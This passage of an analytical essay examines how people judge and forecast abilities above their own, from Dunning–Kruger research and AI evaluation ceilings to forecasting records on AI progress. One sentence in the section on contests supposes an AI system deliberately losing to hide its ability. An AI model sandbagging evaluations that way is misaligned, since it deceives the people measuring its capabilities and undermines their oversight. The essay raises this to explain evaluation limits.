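Only the changes in the best quarter were statistically significant. These students had apparently assumed that everyone found the test as easy as they did, and learned otherwise by reading their peers' papers. The worst students did not lower their estimates of their own performance, even though they had presumably just read several papers better than their own. Dunning describes a similar result among medical students who watched videos of other students' patient interviews. The best interviewers raised their self-ratings closer to their supervisors' ratings, while the worst did not change theirs.

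Across several studies, poor performers overestimated their percentile rank by 45 points on average, but they also overestimated how well the average person had done. Dunning and his colleagues calculated that if poor performers had known their own true scores, the error would have fallen to 15 points, whereas if they had known their peers' true average, it would have risen to 50. So poor performers are ready to believe that others are good at something, but they have more trouble seeing where their own answers are wrong and whose answers are better.

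Teaching also helps people judge performance. In another of the 1999 studies, the researchers gave about half of the participants a 20-minute lesson on the card puzzles, then asked them to rate their earlier performance again. The worst performers lowered their ratings by 19 percentile points. They had failed to recognise good answers because they lacked knowledge that a short lesson could supply, not because of a permanent limit of the mind.

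### Regression to the mean

Critics have argued that the graph of the Dunning–Kruger effect is largely a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 65th percentile, whatever their score. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, will overestimate themselves by more than 50 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, will underestimate themselves by more than 20. The graph would then look much like the published ones, even though the weakest people have no less insight into their own ability than anyone else.

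The example combines two ordinary effects, regression to the mean and people's tendency to think they are better than average. Self-ratings correlate only weakly with scores, so people with extreme scores tend to have less extreme self-ratings. The second effect raises everyone's self-rating, which makes the error larger for low scorers than for high scorers.

Dunning has several replies. Correcting for poor measurement of ability, which might cause part of the regression, hardly changes the result. Offering people $100 for an exactly correct estimate of their score didn't make them more accurate. The effect also appears when people estimate their raw score, which requires no comparison with others. In one exam the bottom quarter overestimated their raw score by nearly 30%, while top performers generally show no consistent bias on such measures. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because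 someone who scored 38 out of 40 can overestimate by at most two marks.

Dunning also objects that calling the effect regression to the mean only relabels it, since that doesn't explain why self-ratings and scores are so weakly related. This is fair, but the explanation might be that everybody has poor insight into their own ability, in which case low scorers have no special deficit.

How accurately people judge their own ability also depends on how hard the task is. Burson, Larrick and Klayman found in 2006 that people generally rated themselves low on hard tasks, so poor performers were fairly accurate and good performers misjudged themselves. Dunning answers that these tasks were mostly trivia questions that people knew they could not answer. He thinks people overrate themselves only when they know enough to construct a plausible response. Hardly anyone would volunteer to perform heart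 surgery, for example, but many football fans think they could manage their team.

Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, asked again whether the effect is real. In an October 2025 talk, reproduced in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning said that critics overlook established methods for correcting the statistical problem. He also described a new study in which chess players believed their ratings understated their true ability by up to 180 points on average. This is a substantial error for people who have a public record of their results, since a player who really is 180 points stronger than an opponent would expect to score about 74%.

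There is no serious doubt that poor performers overrate themselves, but the criticism challenges the explanation that they are unusually blind to their own failings. It has much less force against the finding that weak students graded other students' papers less accurately, because neither regression in self-ratings nor a flattering view of oneself would make someone worse at marking another person's grammar. That finding also bears most directly on recognising superior ability. However, the students had no answer key and no results to look at, so it shows only what happens when people judge answers by inspection.

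### The Cassandra quandary

Dunning and his colleague Jeremy Cone applied the same reasoning to the most able people. If most judges have flawed knowledge, they will often mistake a superior answer for an error. Dunning and Cone called this problem the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. *On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015), a review focused on research that builds on the Dunning–Kruger effect, concludes that most people fail to recognise genius in others, and that organisations have trouble identifying their most expert members and the best advice they receive.

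The conclusion is plausible, and the marking model above predicts something like it, but people can overlook genius even if they are able to recognise it. Suppose that one strange proposal in a thousand is brilliant, and that a judge correctly classifies 95% of the brilliant proposals and 95% of the rest. Only about 2% of the proposals she calls brilliant will be, because for every brilliant proposal there are about 50 others that she wrongly calls brilliant. She would be wise to ask for more evidence before backing any proposal she picks. An outsider who later learned which proposal was brilliant would mistake her caution for an inability to recognise brilliance.

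The Cassandra quandary also depends on judging being as hard as doing. One of Dunning's own experiments shows how people's opinions of their own ability change when judging is easier. Participants spent three minutes on each of three Boggle puzzles, searching a grid of 16 letters for words. On average, they thought they had missed 18 words but had actually missed 154, and their guesses had no reliable relation to the true number. When the researchers showed them the missing words, they lowered their opinion of their own ability, and participants in a follow-up study bet less money on beating another student.

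People had almost no idea how much better a player could be, yet they accepted the evidence as soon as they saw it, because a word that is hard to find in the grid takes only a few seconds to check.

### Recognising intelligence in a short video

People get some information about others' intelligence from brief encounters. Driebe, Sidari and colleagues, in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive*, used data from two studies to conclude that observers can detect intelligence in videos and live interactions.

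Christoph Heine and colleagues studied who is best at judging other people's intelligence. According to PsyPost's *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*, 198 judges watched one-minute videos of 50 people. The judges were 29 years old on average, and nearly three quarters were university students. *The good judge of intelligence*, a forum discussion of the research, describes accuracy as how closely a judge's ratings tracked the IQ scores of the people in the videos. More intelligent judges were more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.21 according to the forum discussion, and judges who were good at perceiving emotions had a similar advantage. The most useful cues were how clearly people spoke and the quality of what they said.

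A correlation of 0.21 is small, with differences in the judges' intelligence accounting for about 4% of the variation in their accuracy. If both follow a normal distribution, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen judges will be the more accurate one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relation.

This result gives limited support to the idea that it takes intelligence to recognise intelligence. But it doesn't show that people fail to recognise intelligence greater than their own, because each judge's accuracy covers all 50 people, including those less intelligent than the judge. A judge could score well by identifying the least intelligent people and failing to tell the others apart. To test that, researchers would have to calculate each judge's accuracy separately for people above and below the judge's own level and see whether it is lower for those above.

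The videos also covered a narrow range of ability compared with the one that matters for superintelligence. Everyone in them was human, so judges could use a lifetime's experience of how clever and less clever people talk. That experience may mislead them about a machine, which can speak fluently on a subject while getting the facts wrong.

### Tasks that are too easy

If two AI systems both do nearly everything a person asks, she may not be able to tell which is more capable, even if she can mark every answer correctly. This is a ceiling effect, where a test fails to separate strong performers because they all score near its maximum. For example, a spelling test of ten common words would not separate a schoolteacher from a dictionary editor.

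Suppose one system succeeds at 95% of the user's tasks and the other at 99%. The second fails only a fifth as often, which could matter a great deal if the task is checking prescriptions. The number of trials of each system that she needs to detect the difference is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the systems are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.95 and 0.99, *n* is about 280. Casual users try far fewer tasks than that. If she gives each system 20, the weaker one will complete all of them without a mistake 36% of the time.

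Harder tasks would help much more than extra easy ones. The stronger system's odds of success are 99 to 1, about five times the weaker system's 19 to 1. If that ratio held on tasks where the weaker system succeeds 30% of the time, the stronger one would succeed 69% of the time, and about 22 trials of each would be enough. But the user has to find such tasks and be able to mark the answers. As systems improve, the tasks that would separate them may become too hard for her to mark.

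Professional testers face a version of this problem. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a system can complete at a given success rate. It calls this the system's time horizon and expresses it as the time a skilled human would need for the task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had just added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose estimated horizon at a 50% success rate was at least 16 hours.

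To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that it fails. When only a few remain, a handful of lucky attempts can move the estimate by many hours, and two systems with quite different abilities may both score "at least 16 hours". Longer tasks would raise this ceiling, but they are expensive because, unless testers rely on an estimate, a skilled person has to spend 100 hours on a task to establish that it takes that long. METR's difficulty is therefore mainly a shortage of suitable tasks rather than an inability to conceive of a system that does better.

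### Preference votes

In many comparisons of AI systems, people read two answers and choose the one they prefer. These votes are useful for finding out which system people like, but they measure ability only to the extent that voters can tell good answers from bad ones.

People seem particularly poor at recognising false answers. In his 2025 talk, Dunning described an experiment in which one group judged whether a set of scientific headlines were true and another judged the same headlines reversed. For instance, one group read that pure alcohol has more calories than fat, and the other read that fat has more. Since one version of each headline must be false, the shares answering "true" should average 50% across the two groups. The average was usually well above that. People who knew more science were somewhat better at identifying true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting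 false ones.

This tendency would make systems look more alike than they are. If a voter approves of 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, she will approve of 82% of the answers from a system that is right 60% of the time and 88% of the answers from one that is right 90% of the time. By the formula above, telling the two systems apart would take about 29 trials of each with an answer key, but about 550 of each using only her approval.

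Adding voters helps only if their errors are unrelated. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of choosing the better answer and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a common misconception reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding more voters will make it even less likely to be right. Dunning makes the same point about organisations that rely on the wisdom of crowds when too few people can identify the best idea.

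Voters may also respond to an answer's tone. Patton and Dunning cite a test that Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar published in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the article, the publisher and the web address. The tools often gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt, though newer systems may do better. A reader could not have told the right answers from the wrong ones by tone alone, but could easily have done so by following the links.

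Researchers can test whether voters have reached their limit by including questions with known answers that are hidden from the voters. If voters prefer the more accurate system when the questions are easy and the gap in accuracy is large, but choose at random or prefer the less accurate one when the questions are harder, their votes on the harder questions no longer measure ability.

### A novice choosing between experts

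People had to judge experts long before there were AI systems. Plato's Socrates asks whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other without first becoming an expert. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

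A novice usually can't check the premises of a technical argument, but she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to. That is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman adds that quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Quick and smooth replies are close to useless as a sign of knowledge in AI systems, because nearly all of them reply this way whether or not they are right.

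Agreement among experts is useful when their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose a novice starts with even odds on some claim, and each expert has an 80% chance of judging it correctly. One expert's support makes the odds 4 to 1, and a second, independent expert's support makes them 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second expert copies the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman proves a more general version of this. Let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts each believing a hypothesis *H*. The second belief multiplies the odds by

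P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*),

and if this is 1, the second belief adds nothing. It can be 1 even if the second expert only sometimes follows the first, provided that he is just as likely to do so when the first is wrong. The same caution applies to several chatbots trained on similar text, whose agreement may reflect a common source.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a follower who chose his leader carefully. Even if he repeats everything the leader says, true or false, his choice is evidence that the leader is reliable, and a novice who knew nothing else about the leader would learn something from it.

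Credentials largely reflect the judgment of earlier experts, so their value depends on how good those experts were. Evidence about an expert's interests is often easier to obtain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice should keep that comparison in mind when reading an AI company's account of its own system, although a party with an interest can also be right.

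Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. But to know that an expert was right in the past, a novice seems to need the knowledge she lacks. Goldman's solution is that a question only experts can answer at one time may be one that anyone can answer later. In 2000 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about engines can see whether a car starts after a mechanic repairs it.

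Success is especially strong evidence of ability when there were many possible answers. Someone guessing at random among 100 options has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right one three times in a row. However, if 1,000 people each guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, one of them will probably get all ten right. A novice who hears only about that person may mistake that luck for ability, so she should choose whose record to follow before the answers come in.

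Using these five kinds of evidence well also takes expertise. The novice has to judge whether two experts are independent, or whether success with old questions is relevant to a new one. This can be difficult, and Goldman does not claim that his list settles every dispute. But the expertise required is often different from the experts' own, and more common. For example, someone can understand that a company has an interest in praising its product without knowing how the product works.

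### Contests and problems that are easy to check

A contest gives a player a track record against an opponent, so observers don't have to judge individual moves, but a short contest provides less evidence than people tend to assume. A player exactly as strong as Lee Sedol would have a 19% chance of winning at least four of five games against him, as AlphaGo did, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten out of ten. AlphaGo's result was much stronger evidence that it was far better than an amateur, because Lee was already known to be far better than amateurs. A beginner can recognise ability many levels above her own through a similar chain of results, in which she loses to a club player, who loses to a master, who loses to a program. Elo ratings turn such chains into numbers.

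Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check can be used to test ability when there is no opponent. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand can mean trying 23 primes in turn, starting from 2, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The person setting such a problem doesn't need to be able to solve it. She can choose two large primes, multiply them with a computer and keep them secret. Formal proofs in Lean can also be hard to find but easy to check, because a computer does the checking.

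Both methods have limits. Many important abilities, such as giving good political advice, don't produce quick results or easily checked answers. Success at one kind of problem also doesn't show much about ability at others, since a narrow program built for factoring would pass the test with the primes. Both methods show only how well a system performed on that occasion. A system with a reason to hide its ability could lose on purpose, so a poor result is weaker evidence of inability than a good result is of ability.

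### How to judge from below

The following procedure is for someone who wants to know whether a system is more capable than she is, or which of two systems is more capable, in a domain where she can't reliably judge the answers herself.

1. *Name the domain and the comparison.* "Better than me at translating contracts" is a claim that she can test, and "smarter than people" is not.
2. *Choose tasks that she can score without her own opinion.* These include contests, predictions that events will settle, repairs that either work or fail, and problems with answers that are easy to check.
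3. *Try a few tasks first.* If everyone succeeds at nearly all of them, she should replace them with harder ones. If she can't find harder ones that she can score, she should report that the test has reached its ceiling.
4. *Decide in advance which systems to test and how many trials to run.* The formula above gives the number for any difference that she would care about. Too few trials may easily show no difference when there is a large one.
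5. *If people have to judge the answers, hide which system wrote them and include some with a known answer.* The judges' accuracy on those shows how much weight their other votes deserve.
6. *Count only evidence that is at least partly independent.* Ten articles that repeat a company's announcement count as one source, and that source has an interest.
7. *State the result as a minimum.* She can say that the system is at least as good as its results. If two systems both reach the top of the test, she can't say that they are equal.

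## Forecasting systems more capable than the forecaster

A system that hasn't been built has no results to score, so forecasters have to reason from existing systems. That may be enough, since a person can rightly expect a result without knowing the steps that lead to it, a state called Vingean uncertainty. But people underestimate exponential growth and give too little weight to possibilities missing from a list, and these two well-studied biases could distort the forecast.

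### Exponential growth bias

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an air pollution index for five successive years, which read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked people to estimate the index five years later if nobody tried to stop the growth. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before it, so the answer is roughly 22,000. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that in some versions of the task 90% of participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Neither drawing the series as a curve nor asking for each year in turn helped.

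Hamann's *On getting it right by being wrong* (2022) points out serious problems with the study. The numbers do not follow an exponential function exactly, and pollution need not grow exponentially. A participant who doubted that air pollution could rise 150-fold in five years may have been judging pollution sensibly rather than misjudging the numbers.

A later experiment removed that ambiguity by stating the rate of growth. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele surveyed 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). They told participants that 974 people in a country had a disease and asked how many would have caught it in 30 days. One group was given the daily growth rate and the other the doubling time, which conveys the same information. Both groups had to answer by intuition, without a calculator.

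| What the students learned | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow by 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Cases double every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases grow by 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases double every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day would have given about 8,600. The median student's answer was higher, but it would be right for growth of about 9.5% a day, so it allowed for some acceleration but far too little. The doubling time made the task much easier. Thirty days contain ten doublings, and 256,000 is eight doublings of 1,000.

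The students knew about the bias. In the two groups, 83% and 91% thought that most other participants had answered too low. This knowledge evidently did not protect them, perhaps because people are overconfident in their own answers. Cordes, Foltice and Langer found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that participants strongly overestimated their accuracy even when they had money at stake. The paper also distinguishes arithmetic difficulties, which a pocket calculator can overcome, from conceptual ones. A calculator can't correct a conceptual mistake such as multiplying the growth rate by the number of days.

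More data can make forecasts of exponential growth worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same curve as three, five or seven numbers. When the numbers covered the same five years, the students who saw three made predictions about three times as high as those who saw seven, and so came closer to the true value. Fewer numbers have larger jumps between them, which seems to have made the students more willing to write down a large figure, though no more sensitive to the rate of growth. Someone who sees a slightly better AI system every few weeks is in the position of the students with seven numbers.

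Other changes of format help more. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, reported that the bias shrinks considerably when a series runs downwards. A logarithmic scale, on which equal steps up the axis multiply the quantity by the same factor, turns exponential growth into a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias. For *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers in April 2020 the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. With a logarithmic scale, their estimates were about right for growth averaging 31% a day but still too low for faster growth.

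So the bias is real and stubborn, but it mostly affects unaided intuition. People invented the logarithmic scale and the doubling time, and anyone who can read a graph can use them. (Whether correcting the mistake also changes a person's attitudes is a separate matter.)

### From 3 hours to 12, or to 192

Suppose the length of task a machine can complete rose from 1.5 hours to 3 hours in four months. The table extends this trend in three ways. The straight line adds 1.5 hours every four months, and the doubling curve multiplies the length by two over the same interval. The last column follows an S-shaped curve that passes through the same two points but levels off at 24 hours.

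| Months from now | Straight line | Constant doubling | Levelling off at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 6 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 24 | 14 |
| 24 | 12 | 192 | 22 |

After two years, constant doubling reaches 192 hours, 16 times as much as the straight line, which takes 42 years to get there. A person who thinks in straight lines could therefore believe an event is decades away when, if the doubling continues, it is two years away.

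These columns illustrate the bias and are not a forecast. Two measurements fit all three columns equally well, so they can't show which column is right. After four more months, the doubling curve and the S-shaped curve still differ by less than half an hour, too little for most measurements of AI systems to detect. Someone who has just learned about exponential growth bias may be tempted to choose the doubling curve every time, which would also be a mistake.

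Assuming linear growth can also make an estimate too high. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. The average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. A forecaster who knows that some capability will be common in ten years, and assumes linear progress towards it, may expect too much for most of the decade.

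### Possibilities missing from the list

In an experiment reported in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), people studied a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". People who saw the whole diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to the last branch.

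Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three branches, so the second group should have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. A third group, whose diagram lacked the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, should have attributed 61.1% to that branch but attributed 22.7%. Both diagrams included the "all other problems" branch, but people did not fill it with the causes they would have recognised at once if they had seen them.

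Part of the shortfall may come from how people define the branches. Someone who finds no branch for the battery could reasonably count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. But garage mechanics, who know what goes wrong with cars, also gave too little to the last branch. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not fully correct for what was missing.

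A list of ways in which AI could become much more capable is a diagram of this kind. Suppose a forecaster thinks of four independent routes and gives each a 10% chance of succeeding by some date. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the routes she missed also have a combined chance of 34%, the chance that at least one route of any kind succeeds is about 57%.

People can also leave obstacles off the list, which has the opposite effect of making success seem too likely. If five things must all go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance of success is 59%. If three more such requirements were left off the list, the chance is actually 43%. The fault-tree experiment therefore implies that forecasts depend too much on whether people are asked for routes or for obstacles, not that people expect superintelligence too late.

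Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Describing one future in great detail could make it seem more important in much the same way.

### Time-horizon trends

METR's time horizons are the real data closest to the worked example. METR estimates them by fitting a curve to a system's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer, so a system's 80% horizon is considerably shorter than its 50% horizon.

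METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. Nobody looking at these figures would draw a straight line through them. But the doubling time depends heavily on which systems go into the calculation:

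| Systems included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 295-fold |

People can therefore agree that growth is exponential, do the arithmetic correctly, and still disagree by a factor of more than 20 about the level it will reach in two years. This exceeds the 16-fold gap between the straight line and constant doubling in the worked example. For forecasters who use logarithmic charts, choosing the period is probably a bigger source of error than exponential growth bias.

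The most recent estimates fall between the extremes. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. METR's tasks do not measure horizons reliably above 16 hours, so it is hard to tell whether the pace has changed since. The tasks are also mostly in software, and a system that can do a month of programming might not be able to do a month of other work.

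### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on long-term risks. It asked experts, and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments), how AI would perform on several tests by the middle of 2025. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened:

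| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A single outcome with a probability of 2.3% doesn't prove bad judgment, because such outcomes happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because the same advances in language models caused all of them. A person who failed to foresee those advances would have got all four questions wrong.

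In 2026 the institute's newer panel of experts again underestimated progress, both on LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems, and on METR's 80% time horizon. By then everyone on the panel had seen several years of rapid progress, and METR's charts were public. The institute wrote that year that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

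The same panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel's missed short-term forecasts are weak evidence that this date is much too late, because the institute's definition requires a system to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The panel could underestimate programming scores every year and still be right that AI will take decades to meet that standard in some occupations. But its members have less reason to trust their sense of how fast AI is improving than they would if their short-term forecasts had come true.

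### Forecasts that were too fast

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent around the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but estimated, very roughly, that measured quantities had advanced at 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best coding agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The best systems scored about 75% that summer.

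If the pace stayed at 65%, an event set 24 months after publication in the scenario would take about 37 months to arrive. There is no particular reason to expect a constant pace. In the scenario, progress speeds up once machines do much of the research, so a shortfall in the first year might grow or disappear. In April 2026 the same group estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with a long-run doubling time of more than six months.

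The authors graded their own work and had to decide how to combine very different quantities into one percentage, so another grader might have reached a somewhat different number. Still, they had an interest in reporting success, and they concluded that the pace they predicted had been too fast. They could grade the story only because they had put numbers and dates in it.

### Dates that moved

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can score these forecasts yet, but people can observe how the predicted dates change.

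Users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimate when the first general AI system, as the site defines it, will appear. In December 2024 they gave even odds that it would appear by 2031. By 26 July 2026 that date had moved to October 2032. Users also forecast when a "weakly general" system, which has to meet easier conditions, will appear. In the months after GPT-4 came out, the date for that was around 2026, and by July 2026 it had moved to August 2028.

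A forecast date should move later when time passes and the event doesn't happen, so this shift need not reflect a loss of confidence. Suppose there is a constant 10% chance each year that the event occurs. The median wait is then ln 2 / −ln 0.9, or about 6.6 years, and it is still 6.6 years after a year of waiting. The forecast date therefore moves a year later every year, even though nobody has changed their mind. The Metaculus forecast followed almost exactly this pattern. In December 2024 the date was 2031, between six and seven years away, and in July 2026 it was October 2032, a little over six years away.

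In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, that date was 2047. The forecast had hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier within about a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. If one year of progress caused that shift, the earlier forecast must have had a weak basis.

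The answers in the 2023 survey also seem inconsistent. When respondents were asked about fully automating every occupation instead of every task, their forecast was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them all should take 69 years longer. Perhaps the word "occupation" brings to mind obstacles that "task" does not, as the fault-tree experiment might suggest.

### What a general inability would predict

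If exponential growth bias were a shared limit that explained these forecasts, nearly everyone would underestimate growth, regardless of what they knew, and their errors would be larger the further ahead they looked.

The Forecasting Research Institute's results partly fit this. Both the superforecasters and the experts in its tournament underestimated AI progress, and its experts did so again four years later. But in the tournament the experts gave every outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, so knowledge of the field made a considerable difference. People can also overestimate progress, as *AI 2027* did.

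A defender could say that people who cannot grasp a greater intelligence will guess wildly, too high as often as too low, but almost any record would fit that claim unless the defender also says how large the errors should be. *AI 2027* was wrong about the pace by a factor of roughly one and a half, in a field where two reasonable ways of measuring the trend differ by a factor of more than two. One would expect an error of about that size from competent people forecasting an uncertain trend. It is much smaller than the errors of the Swiss students, whose median answer for growth of 26% a day was too low by a factor of 67.

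Part of the disagreement must also come from who makes the forecasts. People who spend a year writing a scenario about superintelligence in 2027 probably already expected rapid progress, while the institute's panels include many people who did not. If the two groups err in opposite directions, the errors may come from their starting assumptions and provide little evidence of either group's cognitive limits.

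None of this tests forecasts of superintelligence. Every result so far comes from tests that people wrote and scored, and a forecaster who extrapolates beyond human ability has no results there to check the forecast against. The record does show that people can forecast progress towards more capable systems, with errors that are ordinary in kind and large enough to matter.

### A procedure for forecasting more capable systems

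The following steps are based on the experiments and the record. Each has a limit that a forecaster should know before relying on the result.

1. *Forecast measured outcomes before scenarios.* Begin with something like "the best score on this test on 31 December next year". A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only a 33% chance of coming true as a whole, however convincing it sounds. The measure may still fail to capture what matters, and a test can reach its ceiling before the date arrives.

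2. *Use several growth models.* Plot the data on a logarithmic scale, write down the doubling time, and calculate what a straight line, two or three doubling times and a curve that levels off would each give. Then give each a probability and report the range. In the worked example, weights of 30% for the straight line, 30% for constant doubling and 40% for levelling off give an average of 70 hours, which none of the models predicts. Using several models protects against forgetting one, but the data may be unable to tell them apart, and all of them can miss a sudden change.

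3. *Reserve probability for unlisted routes.* Decide on the amount before making the list, because afterwards the list will seem complete. Do the same for unlisted obstacles. One way to choose the amount is to look at an old list of routes to better AI and see how much of the later progress came from something that was not on it. That gives a rough figure for the past, and there is no guarantee that the next surprise will be of the same size.

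4. *State what would change the forecast.* For instance, "If the time horizon has not doubled within nine months, I will move my date later by at least a year." A forecaster who writes this down in advance can't easily explain the result away. But she can name only the kinds of evidence she has thought of, and if progress is fast, the evidence may come too late to be of use.

5. *Score it.* A simple method is the Brier score, which is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For the Olympiad result the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. Average the scores over many questions and compare them with what a simple extension of the trend would have earned, since a forecaster who can't beat that is adding nothing. Good scores on next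 year's tests are only modest evidence about a date decades away, and the arrival of superintelligence is a question that resolves once, when it is too late to learn from the score.

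## Telling inability from unwillingness

Someone who thinks superintelligence is extremely unlikely may be unable to follow the argument for it, may dislike its implications, may never have encountered it, or may have found a flaw in it. All of these people would give the same answer on a questionnaire. To tell them apart, an investigator has to vary something, such as what they know or the penalty for a wrong answer, and see whether their answers change.

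### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | If someone teaches them | If someone pays for accuracy | If they see a working system | If they suppose the claim true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Little changes, however good the lesson | They try harder and do little better | They see the result but can't say what follows from it | They can't draw the consequences |
| Unwillingness | They follow the lesson and find a new objection | Their answers move towards the evidence | They raise the standard | They reason well if nothing is at stake, and otherwise refuse or change the subject |
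| Lack of exposure | Their view changes a lot | Little changes, unless they can look things up | Their view changes a lot | They reason well once they know the terms |
| Reasoned disagreement | They knew most of it already | They give the same answer | Their view changes about as much as they said it would | They reason well and can say which premise they reject |

Nobody has a superintelligence to show, so the working system has to be one that does something the person said no machine would do.

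Teaching is the best way to separate inability from lack of exposure, because a successful lesson rules out inability to understand what it covered. It is less useful for separating unwillingness from reasoned disagreement, since people in either group can understand a lesson and keep their view. Asking them beforehand what would change their minds can help. Suppose someone says in January that a machine proving a new theorem would impress him, then says in June that proving theorems never took much intelligence. He may be protecting his conclusion, or he may have learned that the test was easier than he thought, as many people did with chess. One revision is weak evidence of unwillingness, but five in a row in the same direction would be hard to explain as learning.

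A person can fit more than one row, for example by being badly informed and also dreading the answer. A group will usually include people who fit each row.

### Paying for correct answers

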